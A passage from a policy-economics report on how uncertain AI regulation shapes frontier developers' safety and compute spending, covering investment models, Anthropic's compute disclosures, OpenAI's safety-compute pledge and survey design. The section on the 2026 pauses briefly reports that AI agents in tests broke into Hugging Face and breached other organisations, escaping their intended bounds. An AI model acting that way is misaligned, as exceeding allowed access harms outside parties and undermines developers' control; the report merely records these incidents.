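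The closest AI counterpart is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties, as Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Trahan published her revised outline of the FRONTIER Act in November, so if the signatories hoped to prevent legislation, they haven't clearly succeeded.

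They may also have had other reasons to sign. Innes and Sam (2008) list several motives for voluntary pollution cuts, including avoiding future liability, heading off boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. A company may even want to encourage a stricter rule if complying would cost its rivals more. For instance, a developer that already runs an expensive test might want that test to become the legal minimum. Voluntary agreements also sometimes appear where there is no strong threat of regulation, according to *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000).

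These motives are easier to tell apart once the uncertainty ends. A developer that was spending extra on safety to be sure of meeting an unclear standard would likely cut back when the standard becomes clear. One that was trying to prevent a rule would likely cut back when the bill fails. Work that customers pay for would likely continue in both cases.

### Lobbying instead of safety work

A developer can also spend money on changing the standard. In the first example, a standard that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 30 costs the developer 158 in total. If the authorities fixed the standard at 100, the total would fall to 100, so the developer should be willing to pay up to 58 for that certainty. Persuading them to lower the average by 20 without reducing the uncertainty would be worth only 20.

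The developer would even prefer a clear standard of 150 to the unclear one. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use a similar argument to explain why large companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's 2017 summary of their work, legal uncertainty harms firms when larger departures from the law make enforcement more likely.

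Lobbying for a clear standard can lower or raise safety spending, depending on how uncertain the standard was. Fixing it at 100 would cut the developer's budget from 142 to 100 if the standard deviation was 30, but would raise it from zero to 100 if the standard deviation was 80. Lobbying for a weaker standard substitutes for safety work more directly. If the standard is clear, lowering it by 20 cuts the budget by 20, so the developer saves money if the lobbying costs less than 20.

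Self-regulation can also replace lobbying, because firms don't need to lobby against a public campaign that never starts. But in the main case that Maxwell and colleagues study, firms that have already restrained themselves lobby harder if the public campaigns anyway, because each further restriction costs them more than the last. So a company that spends heavily on both safety and lobbying isn't necessarily inconsistent.

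### Two models of AI safety investment

A frontier developer often sells its model to other companies, which adapt it and do some of the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer and a specialist that adapts its model for one use, such as medical screening. The regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both of them. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer chooses a safety level, and the specialist can raise it further. Safer products earn more, but each additional step in safety costs more than the last.

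In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the amount by which it raises safety. If the companies share revenue equally and face no rule, each raises safety by 0.25. The product's safety level reaches 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19 after costs.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because doing all the work is still barely worthwhile for the specialist. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the specialist's falls almost to zero. A minimum of 0.38 would do more damage, because the developer would again stop investing and safety would fall to 0.38.

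Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They show that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule for specialists causes it. Rules for both companies can do much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies couldn't rely on a private promise to reach these levels, because the specialist would gain by stopping early once the developer had invested.

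*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result for a market with one model provider and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each customer over the access fee. The customers decide how much safety work to add and how much to produce. Only the customers bear the direct costs of accidents, but the provider can charge more for safer models.

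Tsoy finds that competition generally leads customers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because fees don't fully reward it for benefits that all its customers share. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce total safety investment, although very strict ones could lead customers not to use AI or drive the provider out of the market.

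The two models disagree mainly because their downstream companies respond differently to the developer's safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done, so a careless developer ends up with a less safe product and loses revenue. A minimum standard protects the developer from that loss. In Tsoy's model, customers add to the provider's safety work until it reaches their own target, so a minimum below that target changes nothing. Which model is closer to reality probably varies by industry. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, which most frontier safety rules address.

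In both models, everyone knows the rules in advance. Uncertainty could make a rule backfire more. Suppose the developer in the equal-split example has to invest before it learns whether the specialist will face the 0.49 minimum, and thinks the chance is one in two. Its best choice is to halve its contribution, from 0.25 to 0.125. If the rule passes, the specialist brings safety up to 0.49. If it doesn't, the specialist adds its usual 0.25 and safety reaches only 0.375. Average safety is about 0.43, lower than with a certain rule or with no rule, because the developer cuts its contribution in anticipation of a rule that may not pass.

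In Tsoy's model, enforcement is perfect and fines are large enough that nobody breaks the rules. If companies didn't know the exact minimum, they would probably aim above it, like the developer facing a penalty of 1,000. That could raise safety investment, but it would also cut profits and might make some companies abandon AI sooner.

### What a race does to the price of safety

Much safety research runs on the same chips that a developer uses for its other work. When the developer uses those chips for safety research, it gives up the revenue they would have earned from customers or progress on its next model. Neither loss appears in its accounts as a cost of safety.

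A race makes that progress more valuable. In Gan's paper on racing, three developers compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each gets the full benefit of moving faster but bears only part of the added risk. In an illustrative scenario, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months. The 18-month figure is an assumption, because Gan set the strength of the competition to produce it.

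That model fixes safety's share of compute, so it doesn't directly show that racing reduces safety work. But the first example shows what could happen if racing made safety work more expensive. With a standard deviation of 30 and a penalty of 200, the developer spends about 142. If each unit of safety work costs 30% more, the developer is close to the point where it would stop spending on safety, and at 50% more it spends nothing. With a clear standard, it would still do the full 100 units at the 50% higher price, because the work would cost 150, which is less than the penalty of 200. Racing would therefore cut safety budgets most when the standard is also unclear.

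Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Taking it from customers loses sales but keeps the next model on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays the model and gives safety researchers more time. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that the better source depends on how much customers would gain if the new models were finished sooner. The paper studies a single regulated developer facing a deadline instead of rivals. A developer in a race would probably be more reluctant to take compute from capability research than the paper suggests.

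An industry-wide rule would change each company's incentives, because rivals would have to slow down too. But Gan points out that the White House Accord leaves each company free to choose how much compute goes to capability research, so the reward for speeding up is unchanged. In Gan's scenario, even requiring every developer to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under the common limit on research. These figures rest on one group's judgments about the risk and are more useful for comparing policies than as forecasts.

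Chip controls and data-centre pauses could also affect safety by making compute more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers that divide their resources between safety and performance. It finds that higher compute prices promote safety only if performance scales faster than safety does, and could otherwise make the outcome more dangerous. This result is for developers that are similar to one another, and nobody has established which case applies to frontier AI.

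Governments could remove much of developers' doubt about how much to spend on safety by requiring them to devote a fixed share of compute to it. In Gan's tests, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also makes models more capable. Safety research might often do that, and regulators would find it hard to tell the two kinds of research apart, so developers would still be unsure what they could count towards the required share.

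## What is known about safety spending

Regulators and others would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Developers draw the line in different places, so outsiders can't easily compare their safety budgets or tell whether a new rule has changed them. The best public data on safety spending cover one company's research computing for one week.

### Why the budgets can't be compared

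Safety work can overlap with ordinary business security as well as with product development. For example, protecting model weights from theft also protects a developer's most valuable trade secret. Safety costs also appear in different parts of a developer's accounts. A safety researcher's salary probably counts as research and development, while the computing needed to screen customers' requests for misuse may count as a cost of serving customers.

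How a developer counts dual-purpose work can change its reported safety spending a lot. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research: 6 for safety alone, 10 for work that helps safety and capability equally, and 84 for capability alone. It could report a safety share of 6%, 11% or 16%, depending on whether it counts none, half or all of the dual-purpose work as safety.

Safety's share of compute can also be very different from its share of total spending. Suppose a safety team and a training team each spend $100 million on salaries, but the safety team spends $20 million on compute and the training team spends $1 billion. Safety then accounts for half of the salaries, about 2% of the compute and about 10% of total spending.

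Some researchers want a standard definition of capability research so that governments or companies can limit it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much work as capability research than too little, because a company facing a limit would relabel whatever it could. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Ignoring such activities is sensible for a limit, but it would make their definition a poor guide to safety budgets, which may be spent largely on staff.

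Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and classify every computing job and publish the totals. They think companies could cheat the basic version, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. An error of that size would hardly matter for measuring capability research, which takes 66% of compute in their illustration of a company under no limit. But if the 6% is a share of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire share a developer devotes to safety.

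A rule that depends on the safety share would also change how companies report it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that developers devote a minimum share of their compute, for example 25%, to transparent safety work, with outside auditors checking the split. Developers would then have a strong reason to define safety work as broadly as the auditors would allow. If the reported share jumped after such a rule, some of the increase could be existing work relabelled as safety.

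### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives the most detailed public account of how a frontier developer uses its compute. Tom's Hardware estimated the parts that the company didn't state directly.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
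| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

*The 2025 figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.*

The $5.93 billion is the total minus the other two uses. The figure is a minimum because the estimate for free access is a maximum. It includes safety research, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers.

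The main costs that Tom's Hardware describes in Anthropic's public filing are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. None is a separate line for safety. Anthropic's earlier confidential draft didn't give a figure for safety research either, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In it, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. OpenAI has also filed to sell shares, but its filing is still confidential.

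Even a published total for safety spending would need careful reading. thezvi thinks that in its prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. It may have an incentive to emphasize that willingness when it addresses regulators.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what counted as safety. Alignment research tries to make models act as their developers intend, and interpretability research studies how they work internally.

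Safety accounted for 12% of the research done by AI agents. The largest training runs probably explain much of the difference, since they use a lot of compute but may need relatively little work from agents. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

The 6% figure is conservative in one respect. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. In the example of 100 units, this rule gives 6% instead of 11% or 16%.

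If July's 6% share held for the whole first half of the year, Anthropic used roughly $360 million of compute for safety research, or 4% of its total compute spending. That estimate is 6% of the $5.93 billion, which also includes internal use that may not count as research. If such use made up a fifth of the $5.93 billion, the estimate falls to about $285 million. Neither estimate includes salaries or the cost of screening customers' requests.

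A 25% minimum like the one the AI Futures Project suggests would have required about $2.2 billion over the same six months, roughly six times as much. Anthropic could have met part of that by counting its dual-purpose work.

The July figure can't show whether regulation affected Anthropic's safety work, because there is no comparable figure from before the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also may not represent a typical week, since Fable 5 had returned less than two weeks earlier and Anthropic had just promised compute for government testing. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like this one. If they use the same definition each time, a series of figures would be much more informative than any single one.

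### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about safety compute. Gan notes that in July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years.

OpenAI's pledge covered 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023, not 20% of all its future compute. If it had secured 100 units by then and later grew to 1,000, it could keep the pledge by setting aside 20 units for safety, which would be only 2% of its compute. The pledge also didn't specify how OpenAI would measure the 20% or who would check.

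The available evidence suggests that OpenAI fell well short of the 20%, at least in the first year. It had created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do the work. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that its compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

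Those accounts come from an unhappy period at the company, and most of Fortune's sources were anonymous. OpenAI could also count alignment work by other teams, and the four years don't end until July 2027. But without published figures from OpenAI, outsiders have no good way to check.

The pledge is also weak evidence of how regulation affects safety spending. OpenAI may have made it to discourage stricter rules, since Congress was then debating how to regulate AI. But OpenAI was also trying to recruit alignment researchers, who would want to know how much compute they would get.

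### What extra safety compute would displace

Gan models where extra safety compute should come from, starting with a developer that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Gan assumes these shares but compares them with Anthropic's disclosures. In the model, safety gets about 9% of research compute, somewhat above Anthropic's 6%.

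Suppose a regulator requires the developer to raise safety's share to about 15%. If the compute comes from customers, their share falls to about 35%, so they lose 22% of their compute. Gan assumes that each additional unit of compute is worth less to customers than the last, so the value of the service they receive falls by only 11.5%.

If the compute comes from capability research, customers keep their 45% but wait longer for better models. By Gan's formula, cutting research from 50% to about 40% of compute adds about 1.2 months to the 18-month scenario in the paper on racing. The delay is fairly short because research speed depends on the square root of research compute, and because the developer's total compute keeps growing.

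Nearly tripling safety compute also produces much less than three times as much safety. Gan assumes that half of what a developer normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. Safety knowledge therefore grows only about 36% faster at a 15% share than at a 5% share. A researcher who had only compute figures could overestimate how much a rule had improved safety.

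Which use of compute Gan would cut depends partly on the share that capability research already takes. If that share is above about 64%, cutting capability research sacrifices less than cutting other uses, even if customers could later use all the compute that the research frees. Gan thinks Anthropic is above this level because at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers.

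But that 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research. Tom's Hardware's minimum for training, research and internal use is 66%. Subtracting about 4 points for safety leaves 62%, which still includes some internal use, so Anthropic could be above or below the threshold.

Gan's model is useful for estimating what a safety requirement would cost, but it can't predict what a developer would spend while the rules are unsettled. It assumes that the regulator sets the split and enforces it perfectly, and that the developer has no aims of its own.

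### Whether expected rules bring in money

A responsible-AI team could use a coming law to argue for a larger budget. Managers who would otherwise refuse to pay for a test that brings in no revenue may agree once the team can tell them the law will soon require it. The law would then raise safety spending before it takes effect.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and that work on it had become more professional and routine, but that many teams still lacked training and organisational support. They think policymakers should use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to encourage companies to build up this work.

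The review covers far more companies than any single study could, but it doesn't study budgets. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. Interviewees can describe how they persuaded a manager to fund their work, but they usually can't tell what the manager would have done if no law had been coming. They may also exaggerate the threat of regulation when they talk to their managers, because it helps them get money.

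The timing makes it hard to attribute the progress to regulation. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025. The EU drafted and passed its AI Act in that period, but ChatGPT also made AI far more prominent, and customers, journalists and employees could all have pushed companies in the same direction. The studies also predate the policy shocks of 2026.

The results may not apply to frontier developers either. Much of the field concerns fairness, privacy and explaining decisions, while frontier safety teams spend more time on dangerous abilities and loss of control. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia, so the review offers little evidence about Chinese developers.

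The budget argument, if it works, depends on managers expecting a rule to apply. A team asking for money would probably have a stronger case if it could cite a law certain to take effect rather than a bill with an even chance of passing. This is evidence that a higher expected burden can raise safety spending, and it could mean that uncertainty lowers that spending.

### What companies did when the EU postponed its rules

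The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties should be a good test of whether legal deadlines drive spending, because it changed the deadlines for companies that had already begun to prepare. The July amendment took effect six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied, and delayed those duties by 16 months. If deadlines do drive spending, companies should have cut or postponed their compliance work.

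There appear to be no published figures on whether companies slowed down. Such figures would need to go back well before July, because the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Companies then had eight months to slow down, though they couldn't be sure the change would become law in time.

Many companies probably had good reason to continue their compliance work. Suppose the work costs 6 units and missing the deadline would cost another 20. If the EU postpones the rule by 16 months, a company that waited saves only about 0.7 units, by earning 10% a year on its money in the meantime. Waiting makes sense only if the company is about 97% sure of the postponement. If the delay also leads to new technical standards that make half of the early work useless, waiting saves about 3.4 units, and the company needs to be only 86% sure.

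By the time the postponement was certain, a careful company might have spent most of the money. Its budget would then barely fall in the autumn, even if the August deadline had been its only reason to spend. Companies that had barely started by July would be a better comparison because they still had most of the cost ahead of them, although they may also have cared less about compliance to begin with.

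The postponed high-risk duties also cover only a small part of frontier developers' safety work, and the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer could stop work on a hiring product's paperwork without changing how it tests its next model. If a company that does both cut its budget for high-risk compliance after July but not its budget for model testing, the postponement would be a likely cause.

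### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some training for safety or security reasons in mid-2026, but each was responding to an incident of its own. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also told investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

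These pauses show that developers will sometimes give up time for safety, which a safety budget may not record. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $230 million a week on compute for training, research and internal use. If a pause stopped a tenth of that work for two weeks, about $46 million of compute would sit idle unless the company found another use for it. Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers, so its total spending wouldn't fall. If it used the chips to serve customers instead, the pause could even raise short-term revenue.

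Staff transfers are just as hard to see in the accounts. If a developer moves fifty engineers from product work to safety, its payroll stays the same and it may still count them as research staff. The date of a transfer also limits what could have caused it. The June order can't have caused Anthropic to add staff to its safeguards work before launching Fable 5, although fear of government action might have.

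An incident can raise safety spending both by revealing a flaw that the developer would want to fix under any rules and by making stricter rules more likely. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to find out how its agents had escaped, whether or not it expected Congress to respond. The pause came so soon after the attack that no one can separate the two motives by its timing.

Developers that had no incident would be a better test, since they faced much the same change in expected rules. If they also increased their safety work, regulation might be part of the reason. But they would also have learned about the flaw, and a sensible company would check whether its own agents could do the same thing.

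## Measuring the effect by surveying developers

Outsiders often can't tell whether an incident, a new bill or rising demand changed a developer's budget, but its managers may have a better idea. A survey could ask them what they would spend if they knew the rules and nothing else changed, though their answers would depend heavily on how the question was worded.

### The obvious question

A survey that asks developers only whether regulatory uncertainty holds back their investment would miss any who increase or speed up investment because of it. City AM's *Business chiefs shift investment plans amid geopolitical tensions* reports on a survey of 100 British chief executives by the consultancy EY-Parthenon. Nearly a third had delayed investment because of geopolitical tension, but about as many were speeding it up.

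The question also doesn't specify what the executive should compare today's spending with. One executive might say yes because they expect an expensive law, but that is an effect of the law's expected burden rather than of uncertainty, and passing the law could reduce spending further. Another might say yes because the company would build more once Congress had decided either way. The researcher can't tell these answers apart or learn from either one how much spending changed.

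Existing surveys also conflate unclear regulation with restrictive regulation. ACT | The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports on a survey of 557 small technology firms from August and September 2025. Of the firms that develop AI, 38% named "unclear or restrictive government regulation" as a barrier. A firm could choose that answer because the law clearly bans what it wants to do or because it doesn't know what the law requires. When developers described what had delayed their products, 16% mentioned regulatory uncertainty and 21% mentioned compliance and approval processes.

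### Asking about a named rule

A better survey would name one rule and ask each developer for four numbers. The first is the probability that the rule passes by a given date. The other three are the developer's planned spending over the next year if it learned today that the rule would pass, if it learned today that the rule would fail, and if the rule stayed undecided.

Suppose a developer thinks a proposed rule has an even chance of passing. It would spend 80 if the rule passes, 110 if it fails, and 88 while the rule is undecided. The average of 80 and 110 is 95, so uncertainty lowers its spending by 7.

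The same answers give the effect of expected burden. With no prospect of the rule, the developer would spend 110, which is 22 more than it spends now. An even chance of a rule that cuts spending by 30 accounts for 15 of the 22, and uncertainty accounts for the other 7. If the researcher had asked only how much the bill was reducing investment, the developer might have said 22, which is about three times the effect of uncertainty.

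The result depends on the probability as well as the spending figures. If the developer thought the rule had an 80% chance, the weighted average of the settled cases would be 86, so spending 88 would mean that uncertainty added 2. The researcher should use the developer's own probability instead of an outside forecast, because the developer chose 88 with its own probability in mind.

Researchers should ask about compute and safety separately, since a rule can affect them in opposite ways.

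| | Compute | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the rule passes | 80 | 12 |
| If the rule fails | 110 | 6 |
| Average of the settled cases, at even odds | 95 | 9 |
| While undecided | 88 | 10 |
| Effect of uncertainty | −7 | +1 |

*Hypothetical answers from one developer.*

If a survey asked only about total spending, the answers would show a fall of 6 but not the rise in safety spending. Asking for safety's share of the budget would also mislead, because a cut in compute raises that share even if the developer does no more safety work.

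For compute, the most useful figure is spending that the developer hasn't yet contracted for. A developer that has already contracted for 60 might spend another 20 if the rule passes, 50 if it fails and 28 while it is undecided. The 28 is 7 below the average of 20 and 50, which is a fall of 20% in the spending the developer can still change, compared with 7% of its total spending.

When deciding how much to spend on safety, developers may be more uncertain about what a rule will require than about whether it will pass. The survey could therefore split the first case in two, with one version of the rule listing the required tests and the other requiring only "reasonable" testing. If the developer would spend 11 under the first version and 13 under the second, and expects both to be equally strict on average, the vague wording raises its safety budget by 2.

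A researcher can't tell a delay from a permanent cut by looking at one year of planned spending, so they should also ask about the year after. If the developer would make up the missing 7 then, it has only delayed the spending.

A positive result doesn't mean that uncertainty helps the developer. In the earlier two-regime example, a developer that waits spends nothing this year. If it knew the rules, it would spend 10 under lenient ones and nothing under strict ones, an average of 5, so the survey would put the effect of uncertainty at −5. But if a year's delay destroyed 40% of the data centre's value, the developer would build now and spend 10, and the survey would put the effect at +5. The developer spends more on average because half the time it builds a data centre that it would not have built had it known the rules.

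### Asking for a range of outcomes

A developer that says it would spend 80 may be nearly sure of that figure or mostly guessing. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to find out. Since 2014, the Survey of Business Uncertainty, based at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, has asked American executives for five possible outcomes for their own firm's sales growth, employment and capital spending about a year ahead, and for the probability of each outcome. By October 2019 it had data from 1,743 firms, and more than 70% of its panel were chief executives, finance chiefs or others with finance titles.

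Executives choose the five outcomes themselves, so the researchers don't suggest what a normal answer looks like. This would be useful for surveying frontier developers, whose plans can differ by tens of billions of dollars. The Atlanta team also found that executives made fewer mistakes when asked for sales growth instead of the level of future sales. When asked for the level, some had added or dropped a digit, or switched between thousands and millions. Developers could easily make similar mistakes when reporting compute contracts that run to 2045.

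The two methods work well together. Suppose the developer gives a range of outcomes for each case, with a standard deviation of 12 around the 80 and around the 110. The variance within each case is the standard deviation squared, or 144. Not knowing which case will happen adds 15², or 225, for a total of 369. Uncertainty about the rule then accounts for about 61% of the developer's uncertainty about its budget. If the standard deviation within each case were 40, because demand was hard to predict, it would account for only 12%.

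In the Atlanta survey, executives' forecasts predict their firms' later sales growth, and executives who say they are less certain do make larger errors. But executives overall are far too confident, since their errors are on average four times as large as their own probabilities imply. They also seem to overreact to recent news, becoming too optimistic when it is good and too pessimistic when it is bad. If AI developers had been surveyed in late June 2026, while the government's order against Fable 5 was in force, they might have greatly overestimated the chance of another one.

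The Atlanta team also asks about particular policies. In February 2018, it asked whether the previous year's tax cut had changed firms' investment plans. To answer that question, executives have to work out what the policy caused. With the three-scenario question, they only have to report their plans, and the researcher calculates the difference.

### An experiment with managers

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, told managers about regulation and watched how their plans changed. In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 managers at American firms with at least 50 employees, in healthcare, transport and retail. They randomly divided the managers into five groups of roughly equal size. A control group read a general passage about adopting AI. The other four groups read about:

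- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make firms disclose how their AI systems worked and affected people;
- their own industry's regulator and its approach to AI;
- existing law, such as liability for negligence;
- California's new privacy law.

Managers in the full sample planned to use AI in an average of 3.4 business processes over the next year. Reading about the bill lowered that number by 0.55, or about 16%. It had no significant effect on the total AI budget, but it shifted about 3 percentage points of that budget to planning a strategy, mostly from training staff and buying software. All four kinds of information made managers consider safety more important. Surveying managers only about their total budgets would have missed most of these effects.

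Reminding managers of existing law made them scale back their plans at least as much as telling them about the bill did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about how existing law applies to AI. This is reasonable, but the reminder probably also raised the costs managers expected from lawsuits. The experiment measures the effect of hearing about regulation, which combines the effects of expected burden and uncertainty.

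The managers mostly worked for companies that use AI, and the fall in adoption was concentrated in firms with revenue below $10 million, so the 16% figure is a poor guide to how frontier developers would respond. The researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, notes that the results concern intentions, not behaviour. The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), reports the same trade-off between greater concern about ethical issues and lower adoption.

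A similar experiment could isolate uncertainty by keeping the expected cost constant. One group would hear that a rule costing 10 will definitely pass, and the other that a rule costing 20 has a 50% chance of passing.

Comparing random groups works badly with only ten developers, though. If planned spending has a standard deviation of 20 across firms, comparing five firms with five others gives a standard error of about 13, which is too large to detect an effect of 7. Having every firm answer both versions would be better. If the effect has a standard deviation of 5 across firms, the standard error falls to about 1.6. Executives who see both versions may guess what the researcher is looking for, so spacing the two versions a few months apart would help.

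### Answers meant to influence policy

No published survey appears to ask frontier developers these questions. The App Association's survey is about the closest, but the median developer in it planned to spend only about $46,000 in 2025. In that survey, 59% of developers said regulation had delayed their products, and 90% planned to spend more on AI over the next year. Both can be true, since a firm can increase its spending and still spend less than it would have under clearer rules. Among all the firms surveyed, 61% expected regulation to speed up adoption by creating clarity and trust.

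The association also lobbies on technology policy. In its press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, it stressed the delays and urged American lawmakers to "take note". It estimated that the delays cost each firm an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year, several times the median developer's AI spending. Lost sales at a few larger firms could explain the difference, but readers can't check whether they do.

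In its survey report, the association said 60% of firms had delayed access to "AI tools", but in its press release it called these "frontier AI models". Release dates suggest less delay for the very best models. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, but EU developers could build on it as soon as Americans could. Other models did arrive late, and about a quarter of Meta's releases were delayed or withheld in the EU. Firms may well have been thinking of these models when they answered the survey.

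Frontier developers would have similar reasons to slant their answers, which could bias the result in either direction. Suppose the developer in the first example wants to defeat the rule, so it claims that it would spend only 60 if the rule passed. The settled cases then average 85, below its present spending of 88, so uncertainty appears to raise investment by 3 instead of lowering it by 7. A developer that mainly wanted a quick decision would be more likely to understate what it spends now. If it claimed 80 instead of 88, the apparent effect would grow from −7 to −15.

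The researcher can check present spending against an approved budget, which leaves less room for the second kind of exaggeration. Anonymity helps less than usual because one exaggerated answer among ten can change the average a lot, whereas it would hardly matter among 1,743. A developer therefore still has a reason to exaggerate even if nobody knows which answer is its own. Publishing the results only after the vote would remove much of that motive but would make them less useful to lawmakers.

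### Hypothetical rules and the wrong respondents

A question about "stricter AI regulation" will produce guesses, because executives can't say much about a rule they have never thought about. The researcher should instead choose a bill with a published text, set a date, and ask about the next budget year. It also helps to ask which contract or site the developer would add or drop, since a developer that can't name one probably hasn't made a plan.

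A serious AI accident might lead to a strict law and would also drive away customers. An executive who imagines such an accident when asked about the law will report lower spending than the law alone would cause. The researcher should therefore ask respondents to assume that demand is the same in every scenario.

Even if the questions are good, the people answering them may not control the budget. Between April and June 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for AI, and only 18% said they had full control over AI investment decisions, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*. In the same survey, 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, but some of them may have meant their own company's approval process rather than regulation.

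Safety staff who have spent years citing regulatory risk to win funding may sincerely overstate how much their budgets depend on that risk. Deng and colleagues found that this argument worked especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments.

Different people should answer different questions. The finance chief could give the spending figures, with help from whoever signs the compute contracts, and the head of safety could explain what the safety budget buys. The probability should come from whoever supplied the forecast used to set the budget. The company's lobbyists may know more about the bill, but their estimate is irrelevant if nobody used it to set spending.

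### Missing firms and differing definitions

In the Atlanta survey, 42% of the people contacted by phone agreed to join, and about 43% of continuing members answer in a typical month. Altig and colleagues reasonably consider these rates high for a voluntary survey of executives, but similar rates would be a serious problem in a survey of ten developers.

Suppose the largest of ten developers accounts for 40% of the industry's compute spending and refuses to answer the survey. The other nine report that uncertainty lowers their combined spending by 7%. If the effect on the largest could be anywhere from −20% to +10%, the effect on the whole industry is between about −12% and zero. Publishing that range is more honest than assuming that the largest developer resembles the rest. Legally requiring developers to answer would be better, though they might answer carelessly.

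The researcher also has to decide who counts as a developer. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that participants in a 2019 workshop struggled to define an AI company and that inputs such as skills and data are hard to value. A training-compute threshold would settle most cases at the frontier.

Developers' definitions of safety spending differ even more, but this matters less when the researcher compares each developer with itself. If a developer reports 24, 12 and 20 under a broad definition and would report 12, 6 and 10 under a narrower one, uncertainty raises its safety spending by 11% under both. The percentages match only if the work that the narrower definition leaves out responds to the rule in the same proportion as the rest. Asking developers to report dual-purpose work separately would show whether it does. Each developer should also use the same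 definition in every survey.

### What ten firms can show

There are about ten frontier developers, so researchers could survey all of them. If everyone answered, there would be no sampling error, but the average could still mislead. An average effect of −7 might mean that all ten firms cut spending by 7, or that nine cut it by 2 and one by 52. The results should therefore include the median and the number of firms reporting a cut. Ten firms are too few to show reliably whether, say, developers that rent compute respond differently from those that own it.

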